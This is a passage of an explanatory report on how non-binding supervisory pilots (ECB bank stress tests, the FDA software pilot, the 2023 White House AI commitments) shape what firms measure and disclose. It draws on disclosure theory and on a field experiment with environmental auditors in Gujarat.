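# How non-binding supervisory pilots shape what AI firms measure and disclose

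## What a non-binding supervisory pilot is and how candor can be recognized

A non-binding supervisory pilot is a trial evaluation that a public authority runs on firms, with no automatic legal or financial consequences attached to the results. Authorities run these pilots when they are still working out how to measure a new risk, or when the law gives them no power to do more. Bank supervisors have run them on climate risk and cyberattacks, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran one on medical software. Governments now use similar exercises for artificial intelligence. It is unclear whether these pilots produce honest information. A firm that loses nothing from a bad result has less reason to hide it, but also less reason to look for it. The firm may also still want to impress the people who will write the binding rules later.

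In 2024 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, had 109 of them fill in a 395-item questionnaire on their computer systems, governance and plans for recovering from a cyberattack. According to *Disciplining Digital Risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), the ECB had publicly assured banks that the exercise would not directly change how much capital it expects them to hold, and it published no individual bank's results. In 2023, the White House secured eight promises from leading AI companies, including one to report publicly on what their models can do and where they fall short. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

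In both cases a firm describes itself and faces no automatic penalty for what it says. But the bank writes to an examiner who can visit its offices, compare its answers with those of 108 other banks and come back next year, while the AI company writes to the public and decides for itself what to include.

### Supervisors, capital and stress tests

A supervisor is a public authority that examines firms continuously rather than only writing rules for them. Hirtle and Kovner (2020), in *Bank Supervision*, define regulation as the rules under which banks operate, and supervision as monitoring banks, judging how well they manage risk and making them fix the problems examiners find. Fixed rules work for facts that are easy to verify, such as whether a bank holds enough capital, but judging the quality of its risk management takes effort, context and access to internal documents and staff. Most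 of this work is confidential. A US supervisor can begin with a private instruction to fix a problem and move on to public enforcement, limits on growth or fines. A bank that takes part in a "no consequences" exercise therefore knows that the same authority has these other tools and will examine it again.

A capital requirement is the minimum amount of shareholders' funds a bank must hold to absorb losses. Dzezulskis, Libertucci and McPhilemy (2026), in *Understanding the EU banking sector's capital framework*, explain that supervisors set this minimum higher than banks would choose, so that shareholders bear unexpected losses before depositors and other creditors do. For the large banks under ECB supervision, the requirement now averages about 11.2% of assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The ECB also tells each bank how much capital it would like to see above the legal minimum.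 *Capital* (2021), published by the ECB, describes this "Pillar 2 guidance" as a non-binding recommendation.

A stress test is the usual way to find out whether a bank has enough capital. It estimates how the bank would fare in a specified adverse scenario. Kathryn Judge writes in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that the scenario typically includes a deep recession, a jump in unemployment and a large fall in asset values. If the test shows the bank would end up too weak, the regulator usually makes it build up capital by holding back dividends or share repurchases. According to the ECB's *Frequently asked questions on the 2025 stress test of euro area banks* (2025), the 2025 European round started from 96 banks' accounts at the end of 2024 and projected losses and capital over three years under both a baseline and an adverse scenario.

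In a top-down stress test the supervisor calculates the results, while in a bottom-up test the bank calculates them under the supervisor's instructions, which leaves it some room to choose flattering assumptions. Some stress tests estimate how far a bank's capital would fall, but the ECB's cyber test examined whether a bank could get its systems running again after a successful attack.

### Regulatory pilots and AI evaluations

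In a regulatory pilot, a regulator tries out a method of oversight on a limited scale before deciding whether to adopt it. In its precertification pilot, which ran from 2017 to 2022, the FDA explored whether it could rely more on an assessment of a company when reviewing that company's medical software. Such a pilot tests the regulator's method as much as the firms, so a disappointing result may be due to problems with either.

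AI developers evaluate their models in two main ways. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, for example whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. A safety evaluation measures how the model behaves and whether its safeguards hold, for example whether it still refuses a dangerous request after a user has tried several tricks. Developers report both in a system card, a document published with the model that describes its capabilities, tests and safeguards. They generally choose, run and write up the tests themselves, whereas a bank in a supervisory stress test follows the supervisor's instructions.

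The White House commitments belong with the pilots because they raise the same problem of what a company will reveal about itself when no penalty depends on it. They were not strictly a pilot, since no authority evaluated anything.

### Three meanings of "soft"

People describe all these exercises as voluntary, soft or light-touch, without distinguishing three features. Joining may be optional, the results may carry no consequence, and the authority may keep the results unpublished. These features do not always occur together, as the following cases show. The details come from the ECB's *Stress tests*, the FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) and the work of Wang and colleagues.

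| Exercise | Is joining optional? | What follows from a bad result? | What does the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU-wide bank stress test, 2025 | No | It feeds into the capital the supervisor expects | Results for each bank |
| ECB climate stress test, 2022 | No | Qualitative input to the bank's yearly review | Aggregate results |
| ECB cyber stress test, 2024 | No | No automatic consequence; input to the yearly review | Aggregate results |
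| ECB geopolitical stress test, 2026 | No | No change to capital guidance; possible input to the yearly review | Aggregate results |
| FDA precertification pilot, 2017–2022 | Yes; nine companies took part | None; ordinary review decided on every product | The agency's overall findings |
| White House AI commitments, 2023 | Yes; 16 companies eventually signed | None | The pledges, and whatever each company publishes |

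The middle column needs to be read carefully, because "no automatic consequence" is a weaker claim than "no consequence". The ECB (2024) said that its cyber test would not affect Pillar 2 guidance, but that the outcome would feed into its annual review of each bank. Abidi and colleagues note that serious deficiencies could lead through that review to a higher capital requirement, which is binding. A bank therefore could not assume that its answers would have no consequences.

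Abidi and colleagues use the cyber test to separate three ways an evaluation can influence a firm. The first is capital, because a bad result costs money. The second is disclosure, because investors and customers react to what they read. The third, the scrutiny channel, is the effect of expecting detailed examination, apart from any penalty or publicity. The cyber test weakened the capital and disclosure channels and left scrutiny in place. The White House commitments were nearly the opposite, with plenty of publicity and no examiner, so evidence that either one worked is poor evidence that the other did.

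Making a pilot voluntary affects which companies join and what they disclose. The FDA designed its pilot for companies with a strong record on quality, so the nine participants are weak evidence about the rest of the industry. The agency also could not require them to supply more information than existing law already required. The companies volunteered a good deal of extra information, but the FDA struggled to fit what different firms supplied into one consistent method.

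Confidentiality shields a bank that admits a weakness from an immediate market reaction, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the admission was complete. Authorities also have reasons to be discreet. Judge observes that bank regulators hesitate to run any public exercise that might reveal bad news unless they can contain the damage. In her account, the American stress tests of 2009 could be rigorous because Congress had already provided $700 billion, which the Treasury could use to recapitalize banks that failed to raise enough capital privately.

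### Telling candor from self-presentation

Candid disclosure is reporting that includes unfavorable results and agrees with what an independent check finds. Strategic self-presentation means choosing what to measure, how to measure it and what to report so that the firm looks good, without necessarily stating anything false. For example, a developer might run ten tests and publish only the best six. Wang and colleagues list several ways a company can sign up to a voluntary measure and still change little. It can claim to take part but not act, carry out only some of the recommendations, or act in ways that nobody outside can verify.

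Motives are hard to observe, but four signs are visible from outside.

A candid firm reports results that count against it. The White House commitment on public reporting offers a rough checklist, which Wang and colleagues broke into seven items: capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses, inappropriate uses, safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. A company that writes ten pages on capabilities and a paragraph on limitations has mostly reported what makes it look good. Firms can also appear candid by admitting trivial faults, so the most damaging admissions, such as a flaw that delayed a product, deserve the most weight. Silence is hard to interpret because a company may have kept a promise without announcing it, or may have security reasons for not describing its defenses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge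 this, though they gave no credit where they found no public evidence.

Agreement with outside checks is the strongest sign and takes the most work to obtain. In the ECB's cyber test, most banks only attested to their own arrangements, while supervisors visited 28 banks and had them restore critical systems from backups in a live trial. In its exercise on geopolitical risk, the ECB (2026) found that some banks assumed they could sell loans or raise capital at ambitious prices during a crisis. A mismatch does not prove that a firm misreported deliberately, since people make honest mistakes. But honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the true figure, so a run of errors that all flatter the firm calls for another explanation, though sincere overconfidence is possible. The check also has to use evidence that the firm did not select. On the day the White House announced its agreements, AP's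 *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some of the pledges called for third-party oversight without specifying who would do the auditing.

Accurate disclosures can still give a misleading picture of the industry if only firms that perform well publish them. If poor performers disclose about as much as good ones, the record is probably representative. Checking this requires a measure of performance that doesn't come from the disclosures, and often none exists. Compulsory tests partly solve the problem because weak firms must also respond, but they may not answer candidly, and a published average won't show which of them did.

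Finally, a firm that wanted the information for its own use will tend to keep measuring after the pilot ends, while one that measured to impress others will probably stop. This sign appears late, and it is ambiguous when a binding rule follows the pilot, because the firm may keep measuring only to comply. It is also visible only where somebody collects the same figures before, during and after the pilot. The ECB does this for banks' information technology, through a yearly questionnaire that it runs separately from the stress test.

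### Estimating what a pilot changed

Even a clear change in firms' behavior during a pilot may have another cause. Banks might have spent more on security in 2024 anyway, because attacks were in the news. Economists often handle this with a difference-in-differences study, which compares the change over time in firms exposed to an event with the change in firms that were not:

effect = (exposed firms after − exposed firms before) − (comparison firms after − comparison firms before)

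Suppose spending rises from 100 to 150 at exposed firms and from 100 to 120 at the others. The estimated effect is 30, because 20 of the 50-point increase at exposed firms would probably have happened anyway. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025), a paper on modeling people's life courses from administrative records, describes a famous example of this kind of comparison by the economists Card and Krueger. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992. Card and Krueger compared fast-food employment in New Jersey and neighboring Pennsylvania in February and November of that year.

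The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the event, the average outcome in both groups would have changed by the same amount. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, stress that the two groups may start from different levels. But the comparison fails if their trends would have differed even without the event, as when the firms that volunteer for a pilot are those already planning to improve. Researchers can't verify the assumption directly because they can't observe what the exposed firms would have done without the event. They usually check whether the groups moved together beforehand, but Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often lack the statistical power to detect a real divergence.

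The method also assumes that firms do not react before the event begins and that exposed firms do not influence the comparison group. The first assumption is doubtful for any pilot announced months in advance. If banks in the comparison group raise their spending because they see their rivals doing so, the estimate is too low.

Another difficulty in judging candor is that the outcome in these studies is often a figure the firms themselves report, and no choice of comparison group fixes this. If a pilot leads banks to relabel ordinary computer spending as security spending, the relabeling will show up in a difference-in-differences study as an increase in security.

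## What economic theory predicts firms will measure and reveal

Economists have modeled voluntary disclosure since about 1980, mostly with sellers and buyers in mind. In these models, a firm knows something about its own quality that outsiders don't, and it decides what to show them. The outsider can be a regulator, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, lists a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator as one case of what he calls a persuasion game. The simplest models predict that firms will reveal everything relevant even if no law requires it, and much of the later work explains why they often don't.

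### Why silence should unravel

Suppose firms' quality scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and every firm knows its own score. A firm can prove its score or keep quiet, and it wants outsiders to think as well of it as possible. If every firm keeps quiet, outsiders can only assume the average, 50, so every firm above 50 does better by showing its score. Once those firms have disclosed, only firms between 0 and 50 are still silent, and outsiders assume a silent firm scores 25. Firms between 25 and 50 then do better by disclosing too, which lowers the assumed score to 12.5. After seven rounds it is below 1. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends with nearly every firm disclosing, including those with low scores.

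The rounds are steps in an argument, and outsiders who think it through reach the conclusion immediately. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller of boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. A seller who truthfully announces "at least six" must have exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more, so he gains nothing by being vague. Grossman concluded that where disclosure is free, a law requiring it adds nothing, but he urged "extreme caution" because the result fails when disclosure is costly.

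If the argument held for supervisory pilots, an authority could simply invite firms to report and treat silence as an admission. It needs several assumptions:

- Firms can withhold information but cannot lie.
- Disclosing a result and checking it cost nothing.
- The firm knows its own quality, and outsiders know that it knows.
- Outsiders assume the worst that is consistent with what the firm has told them. Laboratory experiments have tested this assumption directly.
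- Outsiders agree on which results are better, and the firm gains from even a slightly better impression.

The easiest change to make to the model is to give disclosure a downside, which could be legal exposure, help to a competitor or help to a hacker. If disclosing lowers a firm's payoff by c points, a firm at the cutoff t gets t − c by disclosing and t/2 by keeping quiet. The two payoffs are equal at the cutoff, so t = 2c. If c is 10, every firm below 20 keeps quiet.

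Disclosure costs don't always stop unravelling. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, show that full disclosure remains possible as long as disclosing never costs a firm more than its own value. In their model, when only the firm knows its cost, outsiders can't tell whether a silent firm has bad news or an unusually high cost, so they judge silence less harshly. When Bertomeu and colleagues fitted the model to managers' earnings forecasts, they found that managers volunteered a good deal of bad news, which the classical models would rule out. So when one firm admits a weakness and another doesn't, the first may simply have had a lower cost of disclosure.

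*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines another case in which unravelling can fail, where the audience has only a few possible responses. Suppose a supervisor intervenes only when a firm's expected score is below 40. If no firm discloses its score, each firm's expected score is 50, so the supervisor leaves them all alone. A firm with a score of 90 gains nothing by proving it, so unravelling never starts. Firms in many pilots face similar incentives, since the worst realistic outcome is a follow-up visit and an excellent score earns no reward.

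The audience must also know what to ask. Grossman observes that a buyer who cares about a few specific facts can ask for them, but a house has so many possible defects that its buyer may not know where to begin. He sees this as the strongest argument for a general duty to disclose. But he warns that firms facing such a duty may protect themselves from lawsuits by disclosing so much that buyers can't pick out what is important. Authorities usually run pilots on risks they don't yet understand well, so their position is closer to that of the house buyer.

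In Milgrom's model, if a salesman has N results and the buyer can take in only k of them, there is an equilibrium in which he reports the k best. Similarly, a developer with ten test results shows the best three to a reader who will look at only three. The reader can still protect herself by assuming that the other seven are no better than the worst of the three she saw, but only if she knows the developer ran ten tests.

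Grossman argues that a warranty can serve the same purpose as disclosure when quality is too hard to describe or check. For example, a lawyer who can't prove his skill can offer to charge $10,000 for a win and only $1,000 for a loss. Customers believe the offer because a bad lawyer would lose money on it. By design, a non-binding pilot gives firms no similar way to accept a loss if their statements prove false, so its results depend more on someone checking them.

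### When outsiders do not know whether a firm ran the test

Outsiders can't tell a firm that has no results from one that is hiding bad ones. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. In the model associated with his work, managers sometimes have no information and can't prove that they have none. Unravelling fails when outsiders are unsure how much evidence a firm has and the firm can't prove that it has no more. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) traces this result through several later models.

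The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let quality vary evenly from 0 to 1, and let q be the probability that a firm holds evidence of its quality. A firm with evidence discloses if its quality is at least some cutoff t and otherwise keeps quiet. Silence then comes from two groups. A share 1 − q of all firms has no evidence, and their average quality is 1/2. A share q × t has evidence but hides it, and their average quality is t/2. Outsiders value silence at the average of the two groups:

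value of silence = [(1 − q) × 1/2 + (q × t) × t/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + q × t]

A firm exactly at the cutoff is indifferent between disclosing, which gets it t, and keeping quiet. Setting the value of silence equal to t and rearranging gives

qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0

The positive solution is t = s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − q. The table shows the results for 100 firms whose true average quality is 0.5.

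| Probability of holding evidence (q) | Cutoff (t) | Firms with no evidence | Firms hiding evidence | Firms disclosing | Average of disclosed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 50 | 21 | 29 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 1/3 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0.67 |
| 0.96 | 1/6 | 4 | 16 | 80 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | 1/11 | 1 | 9 | 90 | 0.55 |

When three-quarters of firms have evidence of their quality (q = 0.75), half of all firms disclose nothing, and half of these are withholding evidence. The published figures are all true, but their average overstates the industry's average quality by a third. This problem fades slowly as testing becomes more common. Even when 99 firms in 100 have evidence, nine of them can withhold it because outsiders can't tell them from the one firm that has none. The quality cutoff below which firms withhold evidence shrinks roughly with the square root of the share of firms that have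 none, so cutting it to a tenth requires reducing that share about a hundredfold.

The model also implies that a purely self-interested firm will publish moderately bad results. At q = 0.75, a firm with a quality of 0.4 publishes its below-average result because silence would make it look worse. Publishing an unfavorable result is therefore good evidence of candor only when the result falls below the cutoff, where the firm would have benefited from hiding it.

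A pilot can change this without requiring disclosure. If the authority publishes the names of the firms that took a test, a participant that withholds its score can no longer pass for a firm that never took it, so q is 1 for participants and their cutoff falls to zero. In Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, investors sometimes find out whether a firm has received information, and the more likely they are to find out, the lower the cutoff.

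The authority's announcement would need to state how many times the firm ran the test and whether each run produced a usable result. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a test that is occasionally inconclusive, which lets a seller with a bad result stay silent and be mistaken for one whose test was inconclusive. A firm that can privately rerun a test until it gets a result it likes can hide bad results in a similar way.

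The ECB knew that every bank in its cyber test had received the same questions, so it would notice a blank answer, though the public would not. Under the White House commitments, readers could not tell which tests a company had run, so the theory predicts far more selective reporting.

### Choosing not to measure

The discussion so far has assumed that firms receive evidence by chance. In practice, they decide whether to look for it, and they may prefer not to know, which economists call strategic ignorance. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that a disclosure rule can cause it. In their model, as *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) describes it, a seller chooses either to learn nothing or to run a test that fully reveals quality and gives results the seller can prove.

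In this example, scores again range from 0 to 100, and neither the firm nor outsiders know the score until the firm runs the test. Testing reduces the firm's payoff by 5 points.

If disclosure is voluntary, an equilibrium in which nobody tests can't last. Outsiders would value a silent firm at 50, so a firm could test secretly, publish a score above 50 and withhold one below it. Its valuation would average 62.5, a gain of 12.5 from a test that costs 5. Every firm therefore tests, outsiders realize this, and silence unravels as before, leaving outsiders fully informed.

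Now suppose the law requires every firm that tests to publish the result. A firm that publishes nothing must then be untested, so outsiders fairly value it at 50. Testing would yield an average score of 50 and cost 5, so no firm tests, and a rule meant to give outsiders more information leaves them with none. Firms may welcome the rule, because under voluntary disclosure they all paid for a test that gained them nothing on average.

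The example leaves out the firm's own use for the information. A bank that never checks whether its backups work may discover during an attack that they don't, and that risk will make it test them whatever the disclosure rule is. Strategic ignorance is more likely where outsiders would bear most of the harm. An authority can also require the test, as the ECB did, though this covers only the questions the authority thought to ask.

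Monitoring can have a similar effect to a disclosure rule. In Leitner and Yilmaz (2019), *Regulating a model*, a bank can build several risk models and choose which to show its regulator. The regulator can find the others by monitoring, but the bank responds by producing less information. They conclude that a high level of monitoring is still worthwhile when the bank's private gain from the extra information is either high enough or low enough. This is plausibly because a bank with a large gain will build the models anyway, and one with a small gain would have built few even without monitoring.

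Firms also choose what kind of test to run. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that when sellers choose the test, pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. Buyers learn from a pass that a product met the standard, but not by how much. An authority that lets participants pick their own benchmarks should therefore expect them to report mostly passes rather than scores. In the paper's model, a planner can make the market better informed by raising the standard.

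Firms can also distort what they reveal through the timing of tests. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) begins with the American waiting list for liver transplants, where sicker patients have higher priority. Transplant centers must update the sickest patients' scores every seven days and other patients' scores every month, three months or year, and they may send extra updates. Centers promptly report changes that raise a patient's priority but leave changes that lower it until the deadline. As a result, the list gives a distorted picture even though centers follow the rules and report real laboratory results.

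Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez model a decision-maker who can request a test in each of two periods from a party that wants a particular decision. If a test is cheap and the decision-maker hasn't requested one, that party may run it anyway and submit the result only if it is good. They find that when this manipulation benefits that party, the decision-maker should be more likely to ask for further evidence after a favorable report than after an unfavorable one. A supervisor may instinctively do the reverse and send follow-up questions to firms that admitted problems, which punishes candor and leaves favorable reports unchecked.

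### When pilot results will shape later rules

Authorities often run pilots to gather data for binding rules. Firms know this and may hold back information or performance that the regulator would use to set stricter rules later. This is the ratchet effect, an idea from the study of planned economies, where a factory that beat its target one year got a higher target the next. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, models an enterprise that weighs the reward for good performance now against the harder targets that will follow.

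*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) adds a planner who can't make binding promises about the future. A firm has either high or low productivity, and only the firm knows which. The planner offers a payment scheme, observes the firm's output and then sets a new scheme for a second period. A low-productivity firm only breaks even, while a high-productivity firm keeps a surplus, which grows as the planner becomes more confident that productivity is low. So a high-productivity firm can gain in the second period by producing the same amount as a low-productivity firm in the first. To get the firm to reveal its productivity, the planner may offer a larger bonus for first-period output than it would in a one-off relationship.

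Suppose a bank could restore its main systems four hours after a cyberattack, but expects the supervisor to turn whatever time it achieves in a pilot into a permanent requirement. If guaranteeing each hour of extra speed costs €1 million a year, the bank saves €8 million a year by showing a 12-hour recovery instead. A non-binding pilot makes it safer to admit a weakness because it carries no penalties, but it also offers no bonus for a firm that shows its full strength.

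The direction of the distortion depends on how the later rule will use the data. If the regulator will base its requirements on what firms have shown they can achieve, firms have a reason to underperform and to exaggerate the cost of doing better. If it will regulate more strictly where it finds more danger, firms have a reason to make their products look safe.

A promise not to use the results would remove the problem if firms believed it, but they have reason to doubt it because the authority runs the pilot to learn and can't easily ignore what it learns. The ECB gave only a partial assurance about its cyber test, so a cautious bank had grounds to hold back. The problem is also smaller when more firms take part. One bank's result in a pilot of a hundred has little effect on an industry-wide rule, while one company's result in a pilot of five can affect it considerably.

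Evidence for the ratchet effect outside regulation is mixed. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in a laboratory labor market, but competition nearly eliminated them. A regulated firm usually can't switch to a rival regulator, so the results without competition are probably the better guide. *The Ratchet Effect*, which uses nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, confirms that targets rise after good performance. But managers also found their targets easier after good performance, so the study rejects the ratchet effect. This result was more pronounced where long-term commitments were more credible. That suggests regulators with a record of keeping their promises may get franker answers, although managers negotiating targets inside a company are in a quite different position from banks facing a supervisor.

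Firms may also make voluntary improvements to prevent a rule from being written. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett model consumers who must spend money and effort to campaign for regulation. Suppose a new law would be worth 100 to consumers and the campaign would cost them 30. If firms voluntarily deliver improvements worth 70, the law would add only 30, so the campaign is no longer worthwhile. The firms avoid the law by delivering less than it would have. Maxwell and colleagues also tested the effect of regulatory threat, which they measured by membership of conservation groups. Using American data on toxic chemical releases, they found that firms cut their releases more where membership had increased.

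The improvements in this model are real, and everyone can be better off because nobody spends resources on a political fight. But the firms do only enough to prevent the campaign, and they have little reason to continue if the threat goes away. They also need the public to notice, so they favor improvements that are easy to see.

A firm trying to forestall regulation wants its pilot results to look good, while a firm that considers regulation inevitable and expects its own results to set the standard wants them to look only mediocre. The same firm could switch as a bill advances through the legislature, so an evaluator correcting for bias needs to know what the firm expected when it answered.

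### What the supervisor should publish

The supervisor also has to decide what to reveal, and revealing more is not always better. Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, study a regulator that knows which banks are weak. Their main concern is the Hirshleifer effect, in which revealing information prevents people from sharing a risk. For example, nobody could insure a house if everyone already knew which houses would burn down.

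In a simple example, 60 banks must each sell an asset for at least 100 to stay in business. Thirty of the assets are worth 120 and 30 are worth 80. Buyers can't tell which is which, so they pay the average, 100, and every bank survives. If the supervisor publishes each bank's result, the banks with the weaker assets get only 80 and fail.

Now suppose a recession reduces the assets to 110 and 70. The average is 90, so if the supervisor discloses nothing, no bank can raise 100. The supervisor can do better by identifying 20 of the weak banks. The remaining 30 strong and 10 weak banks have assets worth exactly 100 on average, so all 40 survive. Goldstein and Leitner find the same pattern in an earlier version of the paper, where no disclosure is best in normal times and partial disclosure is best in bad times. The later version adds conditions under which full disclosure is best.

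This gives bank supervisors a good reason, beyond avoiding embarrassment, to publish only aggregate results. But the reason applies only to firms that pool risks through a market. It doesn't justify withholding the name of a medical app that misses diagnoses, because users need the name to protect themselves. Confidentiality in other industries needs a different justification, such as the danger of publishing security flaws before anyone has fixed them.

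A supervisor must also decide how much to tell firms about the test beforehand. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) ask whether regulators should show banks the models they use to calculate losses. The question became pressing when the Federal Reserve moved to publish its own models. Suppose the supervisor's model assumes that property loans lose 5% of their value in a recession, while the bank knows the true figure is nearer 15%. A bank that has seen the model can make many more property loans and still pass. If the model is secret, the bank can't exploit the mistake, but it also doesn't know how the supervisor will treat a sensible loan to a small business, and may refuse it for fear of failing the test.

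Banks have made this complaint themselves. According to *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a short account of the same research, they argued that even careful preparation could end in an unexpected and costly failure, and there is evidence that regulatory uncertainty reduces lending. Leitner and Williams show that the regulator can solve the underinvestment problem by making the secret test easier. Some disclosure can still be better, for example when banks have a high appetite for risk or when a capital shortage would not be very costly.

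The case for keeping the test method secret should be stronger when the test is non-binding. Banks become overcautious because failing harms them, and a pilot without consequences removes most of that harm, but banks could still game the test. This argument holds only if banks believe there will be no consequences. If a supervisor keeps its method secret and then uses the results in the yearly review, banks will become overcautious again.

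### Predictions the evidence can test

These models give different predictions about what firms will do in a pilot, and many of the differences are observable. The table also includes the scrutiny channel, which fits the theory well. Milgrom's full-disclosure result requires an audience that can detect withholding, and an examiner with access to a firm's files comes closer to meeting that requirement than the public does.

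| Mechanism | What firms should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unravelling | Weak firms disclose about as often as strong ones | Weak firms stay quiet and outsiders don't mark them down |
| Doubt about whether a test took place | Firms disclose more once outsiders know they ran the test | Disclosure stays the same after outsiders find out |
| Strategic ignorance | Firms test less when they must publish the results | Testing holds steady or increases |
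| Ratchet effect | Firms hold back while a rule is being written and perform better once it is fixed | Results don't change when the rule becomes final |
| Forestalling regulation | Firms' efforts rise and fall with the threat of a law | Efforts continue after the threat has gone |
| Scrutiny | Firms that expect an examiner admit more problems and fix more of them | Firms report the same things whether or not they expect a visit |

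Unravelling, forestalling and scrutiny all predict that disclosure will rise during a pilot, so a rise alone can't show which explanation is right. Comparisons that change only one condition are more useful. If some banks learn that examiners will visit and others answer the same questions without a visit, a difference in their answers suggests that scrutiny matters. If companies publish more while a bill is pending and less after it fails, forestalling is the likelier explanation. Unusually, the ratchet effect can make firms look worse in a pilot than they are, in which case an outside check would find errors that understate their performance.

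## Controlled experiments on withheld results and paid auditors

Unravelling works only if outsiders assume the worst about a silent firm. Laboratory experiments are a good way to test whether people do this, because the experimenter knows what each silent player withheld.

### Silence in the laboratory

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which a sender with private information chooses whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then has to act. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, which they predicted accurately on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough of silent senders unless they got repeated feedback.

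A small example shows why feedback matters. Suppose a sender holds a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The receiver earns more the closer her guess is to the number, while the sender earns more the higher she guesses. If receivers guess 2.5 whenever a sender is silent, senders holding 1 or 2 gain by staying silent and the others gain by disclosing. The silent senders' numbers average 1.5, so receivers overestimate them by a full point on average. Receivers who learn the true number after each round will lower their guess to 1.5. Senders holding 2 will then start to disclose, and soon only those holding 1 will stay silent. If receivers never learn the true number, they have no reason to change their guess, so unravelling stops at the first step.

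So the senders who kept quiet had mostly judged their audience correctly. A supervisor that examines the same bank every year gets some of the feedback that makes people skeptical, because an inspection can reveal what the bank left out of last year's answers. Readers of a company's voluntary report seldom find out what was missing. They also can't be sure that the company has the information, whereas the receivers in the game knew that the sender had it.

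In disclosure games of this kind, a sender can stay silent but cannot lie. Supervisors often rely on an outside auditor to rule out lies, which works only if the auditor has good reason to tell the truth.

### False readings in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, introduced a yearly environmental audit for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification.

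Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the area, cost around 40,000 rupees. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

Working with the regulator, they tested a different arrangement for two years on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Random assignment put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

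- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

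Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. The auditors there did not know this might happen, so comparing the two sets of readings shows how they behaved when they expected nobody to check.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
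| Excess of auditors' readings within the limit over repeat readings, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Average gap between auditors' and repeat readings, all pollutants | −0.30 standard deviations | −0.09 standard deviations |

The particles are soot and dust from boiler chimneys, for which the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Under the old rules, auditors reported only 7% of plants above that limit, but 59% were above it in the repeat readings. The standard deviations in the last row measure how widely readings varied from plant to plant. For one common measure of water pollution, at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per liter and the legal limit was 30. A gap of 0.3 standard deviations would therefore be about 60 milligrams per liter, or twice the limit.

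Bunching just below a limit can have innocent causes. Plants may clean up only as much as the law requires, or the regulator may have set the limit where most plants already were. The repeat readings did not bunch, which rules out both explanations.

Some of the false readings made plants look dirtier than they were. The repeat visits also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors under the old system found it cheaper to write down a figure just inside the limit than to measure and document a very low one. Checking only for errors in the plants' favor would therefore have missed part of the problem.

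Auditors may not be responsible for the whole gap, because plants knew when an auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day, whereas the colleges arrived unannounced. But this can't explain audits that cost less than the measurements they were supposed to include.

### Which change made auditors more honest

Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

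The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because each plant under the new rules got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each one separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. Without checks, for example, an auditor could pocket the higher pay or pass it back to the plant.

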